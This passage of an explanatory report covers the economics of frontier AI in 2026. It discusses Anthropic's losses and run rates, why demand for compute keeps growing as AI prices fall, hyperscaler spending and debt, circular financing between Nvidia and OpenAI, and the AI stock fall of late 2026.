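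The operating loss, which excludes these revaluations, was $693 million for the half-year. It is a much better guide than the net loss to whether customers cover the costs of the business, and the two can move in opposite directions. CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that the net loss fell from $66.3 billion in the second quarter to $23.3 billion in the third. Over the same two quarters, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

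Even the operating loss includes non-cash costs. Anthropic booked a $2 billion charge in the third quarter for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations, and without it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Sacra estimates that the business generated $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of 2026, after using up $2 billion a year earlier.

### How far to trust a run rate

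Developers usually publish run rates rather than accounts, so it matters whether run rates are accurate. Anthropic calculates its run rate by scaling up 28 days of usage fees and one month of subscription fees, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*.

Anthropic's later filings indicate that its run rates accurately reflected its sales at the time. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reports that the run rate had passed $47 billion by late May 2026. Second-quarter revenue multiplied by four comes to $46 billion. The run rate was $65 billion at the end of July and $71 billion at the end of September, and third-quarter revenue multiplied by four comes to $68 billion.

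Run rates are a poor measure of revenue over a whole year, however. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion but booked $4.6 billion of revenue during the year. OpenAI's run rate was more than $20 billion, and its revenue for the year was $13.07 billion. Comparing one company's run rate with another's annual revenue can therefore give the wrong ranking.

Companies also disagree about what to count. OpenAI indicated to investors that its run rate for September 2026 was approaching $70 billion, then told others that it was almost $50 billion. An unnamed source in a Reuters report carried by The Irish Times attributed most of the difference to an attempt to make the figure comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI did not comment.

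The comparison is difficult because cloud companies such as Amazon and Google resell AI models to their own customers. Anthropic includes these sales in its revenue, then pays the cloud companies about 16 per cent of that revenue. OpenAI usually leaves such sales out. The $70 billion presumably included them.

The choice of method changes Anthropic's total revenue by only about 8 per cent, because about half of that revenue comes through cloud partners, whose share is 16 per cent. OpenAI's two figures are $20 billion apart, which is far too much for partners' fees to explain, since at Anthropic's rate it would imply $125 billion of sales through partners. The higher figure must have counted whole sales that the lower one left out, or something else that OpenAI has not explained. Until OpenAI publishes accounts that reconcile the two, the lower figure is safer for estimating how much compute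 it can afford.

Customers can also spend less than the run rate implies. The Indian Express reports that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to use, and many of them can cut their spending by using Claude less. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue over nine months came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, and it will lose some of that revenue if it enforces the rules better.

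### The slowdown in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew by 132 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, 144 per cent in the second and 47 per cent in the third, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. Percentage growth often falls as a company gets larger, but Anthropic's growth also slowed in dollars, from $6.8 billion of added quarterly revenue in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

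Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on the models, writing that users disliked three of Anthropic's releases, Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, was impressive. Hindustan Times reports that daily use of Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, had risen tenfold since early August. If Mowshowitz is right, the slowdown is evidence for the loop, because it shows that customers respond to model quality. But they were judging quality relative to a rival, so Opus 5 could be better than anything Anthropic had sold a year earlier and still disappoint people who had tried something they preferred.

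Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. Customers had begun to watch their bills. A consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). This account is second-hand, but Hindustan Times also describes companies limiting their engineers' use of AI, and large customers such as Meta and Microsoft steering staff towards in-house tools.

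Losing a few very large customers does not explain the slowdown. Revenue from each of Anthropic's five largest customers reached a record in the third quarter, according to The Indian Express. Their combined share of revenue fell from 36 per cent in the first quarter to 21 per cent in the third because other customers' spending grew faster.

Anthropic's claim to be short of compute is more believable because it paid extra for capacity, which a company with chips to spare would not do. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion, about half of its compute bill, on short-term capacity that costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. However, Anthropic uses the same chips for research and for serving customers, so the purchase shows that it wanted more compute, but not that customers were waiting for it.

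A shortage of compute also doesn't explain the quarterly pattern well. In the second quarter Anthropic's compute costs rose by about 64 per cent and its revenue more than doubled. In the third quarter its compute costs rose by 78 per cent and its revenue by 47 per cent. Higher prices for short-term capacity account for some of the difference, and new research projects may account for more. Still, if only a lack of compute had held sales back, revenue should not have grown more slowly in the third quarter, when compute spending rose more.

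Sales growth picked up again in October, when the run rate rose by $10 billion to $81 billion, after rising by only $6 billion in August and September together. Anthropic had released two new models in September. It says Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25 per cent compared with Fable 5. The timing supports Mowshowitz, who had expected growth to recover. But businesses returned from their summer holidays at about the same time, and one good month isn't enough to show whether the new models caused the rise.

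The industry as a whole kept growing, so OpenAI's growth did not simply come at Anthropic's expense. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter was $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year, and by September even the lower figure for its run rate was almost $50 billion. Anthropic went from about $46 billion a year to $71 billion in the same period. Together they went from about $73 billion to about $120 billion, though these totals are rough because the companies count revenue differently.

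### Paying for the next round of compute

The last link runs from revenue to new compute, and Anthropic's revenue covers its current compute bills. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 the company kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue, or roughly $10.8 billion, after paying for serving, partner fees and marketing. That was more than enough to pay for the compute used in training, research and internal work, which cost at least $5.9 billion. A year earlier, Anthropic had kept only 2 cents of each dollar, and outside funding paid for almost all of its research.

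But Anthropic ordered the chips before it had the revenue to pay for them. It probably booked much of its capacity for the second quarter of 2026 between late 2024 and the middle of 2025, when its revenue was less than $0.8 billion a quarter. The compute bill for that quarter came to $5.6 billion, and by then sales had grown enough to pay it. If Anthropic had ordered only what it could already afford, it would have had far less capacity when demand surged.

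Anthropic is now making the same bet on a larger scale. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of its contracted payments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, fall due in the year to September 2027. If revenue stayed at October's run rate of $81 billion, those payments would take 87 per cent of it. In the third quarter, compute took 58 per cent. Anthropic could draw on its savings and the proceeds of its November 2026 stock-market listing, but its revenue has to keep growing if it is to cover the payments as comfortably as it does now.

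## Why does demand for compute grow while AI gets cheaper?

Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). The price of a given AI ability falls several-fold a year, but demand for compute still grows because customers have mostly used the savings to buy more and better AI. It is less clear whether they buy more because AI is cheaper or because it is better, and the answer affects what would happen to demand if models stopped improving.

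### Where the demand comes from

Better models attract more users, and each user needs compute. Invesco, an investment manager, considers growing adoption and improving models the two main drivers of demand for compute, and thinks they reinforce each other. It also admits that investors know little about how much compute the average user consumes. Outsiders therefore can't say how much of the growth comes from new users and how much from existing users doing more.

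Some of the growth comes from work that nobody gave to AI before. A firm that has to check everything a model writes may have no use for one that gets a programming task right half the time, but may pay for one that succeeds nine times in ten. A lower price can have the same effect. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that cheaper serving makes new agentic work viable, in which a model carries out many steps by itself. If a job takes 200 calls to a model, a firm may leave it undone at 10 cents a call, when it costs $20, but pay for it at one cent a call, when it costs $2.

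*State of AI* (2026) found signs that lower prices can increase total use of AI in 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies. When some capable models became very cheap, people gave them more tasks and longer inputs and let them make more attempts, and total use rose sharply.

Each task can also take more compute than before. Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, work through intermediate steps before answering. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI explains that these models become more accurate on many tasks the longer they think, so customers can pay for more compute to get a better answer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

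*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), the source of that figure, also measured how the cost of running the best model available changed over time. For each model, it multiplied the number of tokens used on a benchmark, or standard test, by the price of those tokens. The cost rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. The range is rough because only five to seven models set a record on each test.

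This rise happened even though tokens got cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the token price falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, so the best available result costs ten times as much. Longer tasks probably make training more expensive too, because a model practises on huge numbers of tasks during reinforcement learning and the developer pays for every attempt.

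Better hardware meets part of the growing demand. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw compute could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier.

### Jevons and the rebound effect

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines increased coal use. They made energy from coal cheaper, so people used much more of that energy. *Position* (2026), a paper about taxing AI tokens, describes the same argument applied to AI, that people will use more of it as it becomes cheaper.

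When AI gets cheaper, people use more of it, which economists call a rebound effect. The extra use may cancel only part of the saving, or it may exceed the saving. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) calls the second case backfire.

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one per cent. Total spending is the price multiplied by the amount bought, so a price cut raises total spending only if the elasticity is greater than one (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*).

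Suppose that the price of a token falls tenfold and use rises thirtyfold. Customers now buy 30 times as much at a tenth of the price, so they spend three times as much. For changes this large, the elasticity is a ratio of logarithms:

log 30 ÷ log 10 ≈ 1.5

The table shows what the same tenfold price cut would do at other elasticities.

| Elasticity | Use | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as high | down by 68% |
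| 1 | 10 times as high | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as high | 3.2 times as high |

Spending on AI and demand for compute don't always grow at the same rate. Suppose the price per token falls to a tenth and people use thirty times as many tokens, so spending triples. If the price fell because new software needs only a tenth of the compute for each token, demand for compute also triples. If it fell because competition squeezed profit margins, each token needs as much compute as before, so demand for compute rises thirtyfold. A price war could therefore leave developers paying for far more chips while their revenue grows much less.

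### Cheaper or better?

The calculation above treats the whole thirtyfold rise as a response to price, which economists call a movement along the demand curve. A more capable model shifts the curve itself, because people want more of it at every price. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) models both effects. In its equations, the price customers will pay for a token falls as the developer sells more tokens and rises with the model's quality.

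Suppose the price cut alone would have raised use fivefold, and better models raised it a further sixfold. Use still rises thirtyfold and spending still triples, but the true elasticity is only 0.7. Without better models, the price cut would have halved spending.

In that example, a developer whose models stopped improving would earn less with every further price cut. Invesco, however, argues that demand for compute should keep rising even if frontier development slowed, because today's best abilities would keep getting cheaper and adoption would keep growing. That is plausible, especially as many firms have barely started using AI, but Invesco doesn't estimate the elasticity, and more demand for compute would not guarantee more revenue.

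Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) notes that measuring how demand responds to price would require price changes within a single model. Researchers rarely see such changes. Closed models, which only the developer and its partners can offer, hardly ever change price after release, and Anthropic charged the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Demirer and colleagues get a better estimate by studying open models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies host the same open model at different prices, so quality stays fixed while the price varies. When they compared daily use of all models on OpenRouter, the elasticity seemed to be 0.55. But better models both cost more and attract more use, which hides part of the effect of price. When they compared hosts of the same model, the estimate rose to between 1.08 and 1.11.

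Even that doesn't mean cheaper AI raises total spending, because a host that cuts its price can win customers from another host without anybody using more AI. OpenRouter's software also automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. The elasticity of the whole market must therefore be lower, so Demirer and colleagues conclude that a price cut is unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. They leave open a larger effect in the long run, because firms need time to decide how to use AI.

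Elasticity estimates for ordinary cloud computing also fall above and below one. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* lists an estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013 and newer estimates mostly between 0.5 and 0.94. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports 1.42 for AI, but that figure comes from a simulated price cut, so it reflects the researchers' assumptions rather than how real customers behaved.

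On this evidence, lower prices alone probably don't explain why spending has grown so fast, and better models and wider adoption account for much of the growth. Studies of new model releases only partly support this. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained users without immediately taking many from other models, but only Grok Code Fast 1 visibly lifted total use above its existing trend. But that trend was already steep, and a steady stream of better models may have caused it.

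### How fast have prices fallen?

How much AI's price has changed depends on what researchers hold fixed. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that could match a given benchmark score, and found that its price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small model, scored 53 per cent and cost $0.12 per million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the price of matching GPT-4 on this test fell by an average factor of 40 a year. It is less sure that the fastest declines will last, because they were also the most recent.

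Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. Their measure includes the extra tokens that reasoning models use, and their data start later, so they may miss an unusually fast early period. They attribute about a threefold yearly decline to better algorithms and most of the rest to better hardware and stronger competition.

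Buyers of the most advanced models see little of this decline. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that token prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but followed no clear trend for flagship models. The study attributes the flagship result to the high price of reasoning models, which cost on average 31.5 times as much as models without reasoning.

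*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the whole market instead of the cheapest model at each level of capability, combining 21,024 list prices with a capability score based on many benchmarks. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. The average list price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from developers selling better models at similar prices. Zhu found no clear decline in the price for a given level of capability in the first seven months of 2026.

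The size of Zhu's estimate depends on which benchmarks are included. Six of them may have leaked into models' training data, which would make newer models look better than they are. Without those six, the estimated decline is slower, at about 30 per cent a year, and two of the three ways of calculating it give results consistent with no decline.

Zhu's prices are also list prices, before any discounts, and they don't include the latest cuts. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 per cent in September 2026, after OpenAI had cut prices fivefold in July. It also cites data from the research firm Morningstar in which the price of processing text fell by 97 per cent in under two years, from $17 to 50 cents. That is much faster than Zhu's estimate, and the article doesn't explain how Morningstar chose the models.

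Zhu's result helps explain why researchers struggle to separate cheaper AI from better AI. Demirer and colleagues found that customers on OpenRouter paid about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens throughout 2025. Over the same year, the capability index score of the model behind the typical token rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Use grew while the price per token stayed stable, which looks like a shift of the demand curve. But the price per unit of capability fell, so the same purchases also look like a movement along the curve.

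Most customers care about the price of a finished task, but the evidence on that price is the weakest. Zhu tried to measure it in three ways. Two show it rising and one shows it falling, but none rules out the opposite. The main problem is that Zhu had only one count of the tokens each model uses, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. Zhu therefore withdrew a result about tasks that had appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

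Zhu also cites a very different estimate by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, who find that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in their study, so the data can't confirm or refute their estimate. The two estimates also measure different things, because Emberson and Roodman track the cheapest way to get a task done, which customers may not choose.

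### Why demand might level off

Hindustan Times describes a brief craze in 2026 for "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. Some companies have since capped their engineers' use of AI. A fixed budget makes the price elasticity of demand exactly one. If a firm allows each engineer $500 a month and the price halves, the engineer gets twice as many tokens but the firm still pays $500. Price cuts can't increase the AI developer's revenue from that firm, but a better model might if it leads the firm to raise the cap.

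Cheap open models are another threat to developers' revenue. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of similar measured capability. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail closed ones in performance by about four months. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled 13 per cent of text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August.

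Open models have gained share before and then lost it. On OpenRouter, their share rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then fell back to 25 per cent by December, after xAI's closed models became popular. The rise in Vercel's figures may also reverse, or it may mean that open models are now good enough for most of the work its customers do.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to think about which work will move to cheap models. It compares two software engineers. One gives the model short tasks and wants it to get as many right as possible. Scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so cheap models eventually come close to that limit and the engineer has little reason to pay for anything better. The other wants the model to handle the longest task it can. Task length has no upper limit, so the best models may stay ahead permanently.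 The paper proves the first case in general: if a measure of performance has a ceiling, the gap between cheap and expensive models shrinks towards zero.

Customers already seem to sort their work this way. Demirer and colleagues found that translation requests on OpenRouter went to models with an average capability score of 0.32, and programming requests to models averaging 0.51. Most traffic went to models well below the best available one, which scored above 0.7. Even the 90th percentile of all traffic was only about 0.6.

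A survey of executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that many firms are also slow to adopt AI. One reason may be that models still can't replace employees in many jobs. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its capability index. None met the standard it expects of its employees. Slow adoption limits demand today, but it also leaves many firms that could become customers later.

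### Traffic is not spending

On Vercel, open models handled most of the traffic, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of all spending. This is possible because prices differ so much. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models had about 80 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter and cost six times as much as open ones. The table uses that price ratio to show what happens if customers move to open models and total traffic stays the same.

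| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models, $6 per unit | 80 units, $480 | 50 units, $300 |
| Open models, $1 per unit | 20 units, $20 | 50 units, $50 |
| Closed models' share of spending | 96% | 86% |

Closed models keep most of the spending after losing nearly two-fifths of their traffic, so traffic alone doesn't show that customers have stopped paying for the best models. But despite this large share of spending, the developers' revenue falls from $480 to $300, and total traffic would have to grow by 60 per cent to restore it.

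Total revenue shows that the industry has avoided this so far. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew by roughly 60 per cent between the second quarter of 2026 and September, a period that includes most of the months when open models gained ground on Vercel. Anthropic's sales also depend heavily on new models. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter. If Anthropic had offered nothing newer, customers might have bought its older models, but it probably couldn't have charged as much for them, because open models are only four months behind.

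Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, told Yeni Şafak that even a 90 per cent price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. Usage would have to grow tenfold after such a cut to restore spending. If it grew fivefold a year, that would take about 17 months, and a developer with fixed payments for compute would have to cover the shortfall until then. Khan's argument also assumes that usage will keep growing rapidly, which is the point in dispute.

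A move to open models would weaken the funding loop even if people used more AI than ever. Open models need chips too, so demand for compute could keep rising. But the money would go to the companies that host the models, and most of those companies don't train frontier models.

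## How much of the expansion depends on investors and debt?

Large technology companies still pay for most of the AI expansion with cash from their existing businesses, but investors and lenders pay for a growing part of it. Figures from Amazon (2026) imply that its operations covered about 80 per cent of its spending on data centres, chips and other lasting assets in the year to September 2026. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the share was 82 per cent in the latest quarter. A year earlier, Alphabet's operations brought in twice what it spent on such assets, according to the accounts discussed in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI depends far more on outside money, as do smaller cloud companies that borrow to buy chips and rent them out.

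### How expectations turn into compute

In the loop of expectations, a better model raises a developer's valuation, which makes it cheaper to raise money for more compute. This loop can bring in money much faster than sales can. OpenAI announced $110 billion of financing in February 2026, according to IDC's *Do AI Markets Face a Circular Financing Problem?* (2026). That is more than eight times its 2025 revenue. Anthropic raised $91 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33 billion. The listing raised more than the $70.7 billion that Anthropic is contracted to pay in the year to September 2027.

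Lenders respond to expectations too. Suppose a cloud company expects new chips to return 12 per cent a year. If it can borrow at 8 per cent, it buys them. If lenders become nervous and want 18 per cent, it would lose money on them, so it doesn't order them, even if it has as many customers as before.

Share prices can turn within days. Anthropic's shares sold for $83 at the listing and traded as low as $73.85 six days later, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) reports that they had reached $110.76 by 1 December, which is 50 per cent above the low. Anthropic's sales can't have changed nearly that much in a week. A fall in the share price doesn't take back money a company has already raised, but it makes the next round more expensive. A market fall should therefore affect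 chip orders only after a delay.

### What the hyperscalers spend

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are the four largest hyperscalers, companies that run data centres on a very large scale. After first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put their planned capital expenditure (capex), or spending on lasting assets, at about $725 billion for 2026. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon has since added $20 billion to its plan. For 2027, NDTV Profit reports an expected total of more than $1.04 trillion, citing research by the investment bank Jefferies.

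Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. The table gives the latest figures for three of the four companies, in billions of dollars. Microsoft's figures come from CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*, and NDTV Profit is the source for Amazon's quarterly cash flow.

| | Planned capex, 2026 | Free cash flow, July to September 2026 |
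|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | −35 |
| Alphabet | 195 to 205 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 175 | 18.6 |

Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in the quarter, but it spent $51.4 billion on capex. It still reported a profit of $26.2 billion, because accountants spread the cost of a chip or a building over the years the company uses it. Only $8.4 billion of such costs counted against profit that quarter, so much of today's spending will reduce profits in later years.

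The shortfall makes Alphabet look weaker than it is. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) reports that a $5.2 billion payment for a European fine reduced Alphabet's cash flow, and that the company held $265.1 billion in cash and securities. It could have covered the shortfall from those holdings, but it sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares, together more than four times the shortfall. It may have been preparing for larger bills, since it has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to meet its plan. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) cites a poll in which analysts expect negative free cash flow until the quarter ending in September 2027.

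Microsoft had cash left over, partly because its capex came in almost $5 billion below its forecast. The company told CNA that outside suppliers had delivered capacity late and that its plans had not changed.

Most of the hyperscalers' cash comes from advertising, online shopping, office software and ordinary cloud computing rather than AI, so for the AI loop it is another kind of outside money. *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, estimates that Microsoft and Amazon together earn $60 billion to $70 billion a year from AI, against about $400 billion of capex in 2026. That comparison makes the gap look much larger than it is, because the assets last for more than one year and some of Amazon's spending goes on robots and satellites. If the assets last five years on average, they cost about $80 billion a year before electricity and staff, or about $133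 billion if they last three. AI revenue probably still falls short of the cost of the assets.

The hyperscalers' borrowing has grown quickly. The Business Times puts their bond sales at about $17 billion in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026. The Polish newspaper Parkiet, citing Bloomberg Intelligence, gives a total of more than $400 billion for 2026 so far, but that count probably includes more companies. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts expect capex to exceed operating cash flow by 2027 at six of seven large spenders, with Microsoft the exception. They expect CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, to spend three times what its operations bring in.

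Bond totals also leave out some borrowing. Meta arranged $27 billion for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana through a separate legal entity with the lender Blue Owl Capital, an arrangement that keeps the debt off Meta's balance sheet. The European Central Bank has warned that such debt is hard for outsiders to trace.

Chinese companies rely more on shareholders than on lenders. According to Parkiet, four Chinese developers raised about 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, after raising about 9 billion by 2025. China's AI developers earn roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so investors' expectations must account for most of that increase too.

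### A circular deal in both companies' accounts

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, whose data centres will use Nvidia chips. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion of leases on a data centre campus for OpenAI, according to The Business Times.

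The table shows a simplified version of the investment, in which OpenAI spends the full $30 billion on Nvidia chips, the chips cost Nvidia $10 billion to make, and they last five years. In practice, OpenAI rents much of its compute from cloud companies, which buy the chips.

| Step | Nvidia's accounts | OpenAI's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys shares in OpenAI | Cash falls by $30 billion, and Nvidia records a stake worth $30 billion | Cash rises by $30 billion, with no revenue |
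| Nvidia makes the chips and OpenAI buys them | Revenue of $30 billion, costs of $10 billion, profit of $20 billion | Cash falls by $30 billion, and OpenAI records chips worth $30 billion |
| OpenAI uses the chips for five years | Gains or losses if the value of the stake changes | A cost of $6 billion every year |

After the second step, Nvidia has $10 billion less cash than it started with, a stake it values at $30 billion, and a reported profit of $20 billion. OpenAI has the chips and owes nothing for them, though its earlier shareholders now own a smaller part of the company. The chips and the sale are real, but nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything yet. Nvidia reports its profit immediately, while OpenAI records the cost of the chips over five years.

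If OpenAI then failed, Nvidia would have to write off its $30 billion stake. The $20 billion profit on the chips would offset part of that, leaving a loss of $10 billion, which is what Nvidia spent making them. If other customers had been waiting to buy the chips for cash, Nvidia would also have missed out on a $20 billion profit.

The lease guarantee exposes Nvidia to a different risk. Nvidia pays nothing as long as the rent is paid, and the campus is easier to finance because lenders can rely on Nvidia's credit as well as OpenAI's. But if OpenAI ran out of money, Nvidia would have to cover the rent and could lose its investment and a major customer at the same time.

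Changes in developers' valuations also affect the profits of companies that own stakes in them. Amazon's profit for the third quarter of 2025 included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on its investment in Anthropic. A year later, Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings, partly because of its stake in SpaceX.

### Do circular deals inflate demand?

Critics argue that a supplier's sales are weak evidence of demand if the supplier provided the money for them. The Business Times questions whether banks, hospitals, shops and factories will pay enough to justify the investment, though it doesn't deny that demand exists. Much of the industry's future business depends on OpenAI, which IDC expects to lose money until at least 2029. Oracle has a contract worth about $300 billion to supply OpenAI with compute. When Microsoft's backlog of contracted sales passed $600 billion, about 45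 per cent of it came from OpenAI, according to IDC. OpenAI can't pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of compute unless its revenue grows enormously or investors keep supplying cash.

The industry replies that customers are using the chips and paying for them. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, says customers take up new capacity almost as fast as Amazon can install it. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but sales at Amazon's cloud division rose 39 per cent in a year. Those sales are only partial evidence, though, because some of the division's customers are AI developers spending investors' money.

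Anthropic's accounts support the industry's case better, because its revenue is well above its compute bill and comes mostly from customers outside its five largest. Nvidia's $30 billion stake in OpenAI is also small compared with Nvidia's total sales. If all of that money had come back as chip orders in one year, it would have been about 14 per cent of the $216 billion in annual revenue that IDC reports for Nvidia.

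The criticism is therefore stronger for future orders than for current sales. A company can use and pay for all its chips today while its suppliers build for contracts it can't yet afford.

Two figures could settle much of the dispute: how much of suppliers' revenue comes from companies they have funded, and how much of cloud companies' compute serves paying customers outside the AI industry. IDC thinks the companies have no incentive to publish them. It suggests watching whether businesses renew their subscriptions to AI software, since a bank or a hospital that renews is spending its own money after seeing the results. The head of IDC's business-software research wrote the analysis and may be inclined to see business software as decisive, but the test is a good one. The results so far are mixed at best, as few organisations in IDC's surveys report measurable financial gains from AI.

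### The fall in October and November 2026

In late 2025, investors seemed unworried about circular deals. Transformer's *The markets aren't bracing for an AI crash* noted that Nvidia had just become the first company worth $5 trillion.

Signs of worry appeared in credit markets before shares fell. A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower failing to repay. The Business Times reported that weekly trading in these swaps for seven AI-related companies passed $9 billion in September 2026, more than four times July's level. The Nasdaq, a share index with many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October and then began to fall. By 23 October, CoreWeave's shares had fallen more than 38 per cent in a month.

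A sharper fall followed the US midterm elections, in which Democrats did well and voters backed limits on data centres. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, dropped 4.4 per cent (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30 per cent of the US data centre capacity due to open in 2028 (cited in Reuters, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*). Shares recovered briefly, and CoreWeave's jumped 24.7 per cent (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*). The Nasdaq then fell 5.28 per cent on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's listing.

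On 25 November the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest companies on the exchange, briefly stood 20 per cent below its October record. Insurance against default by Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave reached record prices. At that day's prices, CoreWeave's bonds would return almost 18 per cent a year if the company repaid them. Few projects would earn enough to justify borrowing at that rate.

AI finance was only one cause of the fall. CNA also mentions proposed tariffs and rising inflation, and The Business Times adds a leadership crisis at Nvidia. The episode shows how quickly raising money can become more expensive for AI companies, but not how much of the change came from doubts about AI itself.

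Markets have since recovered part of the loss. The S&P 500 had fallen more than 11 per cent below its record, but by 1 December it was 5.3 per cent below, according to AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). Nvidia's shares were still down about 34 per cent. Amazon announced that day that it was seeking $13 billion through notes that investors can convert into shares, so the strongest companies still expected to find lenders. Weaker borrowers face much harsher terms. In October, Oracle had already promised to raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing for AI through its 2030 financial year.

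The hyperscalers hadn't announced large cuts to their plans, and Alphabet had said in October that its spending would rise significantly in 2027. A few weeks of lower prices may be too short to affect orders that companies place a year or more ahead.

Investors and suppliers could be hurt even if spending only levelled off. Suppose the hyperscalers raise capital spending from $400 billion to $700 billion one year and keep it at $700 billion the next. Their suppliers' sales growth would drop from 75 per cent to zero. Shares priced for more growth would fall, and suppliers that had borrowed to expand would still owe the same interest.

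### What earlier booms left behind

Investors have overestimated demand for new infrastructure before. The Business Times describes Britain's railway mania, which collapsed in 1847 and ruined thousands of investors, and the overbuilt American lines that contributed to financial panics later in the century. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies spent about $500 billion on their networks. By 2001 they were using only a few per cent of the optical fibre they had laid in the United States, and large companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing collapsed.

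Many of the early investors lost their money, but the tracks and cables remained. New owners bought bankrupt networks for a small fraction of what they had cost to build, and some made large profits. The fibre now carries internet traffic.

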